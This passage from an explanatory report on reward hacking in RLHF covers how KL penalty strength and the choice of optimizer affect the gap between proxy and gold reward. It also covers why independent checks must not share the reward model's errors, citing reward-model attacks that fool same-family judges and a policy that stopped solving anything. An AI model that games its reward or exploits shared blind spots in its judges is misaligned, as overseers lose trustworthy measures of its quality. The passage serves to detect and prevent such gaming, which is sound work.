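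The KL penalty also affects how far the reward falls. Wang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005 in their main runs, and the gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. In single runs, it fell by 0.067 standard deviations with a coefficient of 0.001 and by no more than 0.007 with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. The penalty had a much larger effect in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, where the true reward collapsed without it.

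The optimizer can affect which reward model flaw appears. For the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen reward model, Wang and colleagues estimated that formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the proxy–gold gap by the end of RLOO training. It accounted for none of the growth under best-of-n sampling, even with 256 samples.

A developer should therefore use the planned optimizer and settings in the trial. A second run with a weaker KL penalty could serve as a stress test, since it lets the policy drift further in the same number of steps. Hacking in that run would show that the policy can find an exploit, but not that it would do so under the stronger penalty.

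### Choosing an independent check

The measure of true quality must not share the reward model's errors, and Bukharin and colleagues' attacks show that two models can overrate the same responses. People judged 83% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward successful, but Llama 405B counted only 24% as successful, apparently because it also overrated many of the same responses. DeepSeek-R1, from another model family, counted 71%. Llama 405B did much better on attacks against the other two reward models, counting 99% and 82% as successful, so its low figure for the Nemotron model may be partly due to their shared family.

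In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o both labeled the judges' training data and graded the final policies. The researchers therefore compared 100 pairs of responses themselves, without knowing which policy had written which. They preferred the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to the untrained one in 72 pairs, while GPT-4o preferred it in 80. This confirms that training helped, but not how the judges rank, because the comparison did not include policies trained with the other judges.

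Wang and colleagues took more precautions, averaging two gold reward models built on different base models and checking the result with two Gemma 4 judges and Claude Haiku 5.5. The two gold models agreed on 91% of test pairs, and the outside judges agreed with the gold models' average on 85% to 87%. Both gold models come from the Skywork series, so some of their closer agreement may reflect shared errors. High agreement before training also doesn't guarantee agreement on the unusual responses a policy produces later, so the outside judges need to be tested on those too.

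When answers can be checked, as in mathematics, correctness is a better measure than another model's score. For open-ended tasks, people can compare a sample of responses from the start and end of the trial. A very small sample can be enough to reveal a severe failure. Reading one response from the policy trained with the Qwen process reward model would have shown that the policy no longer solved anything.
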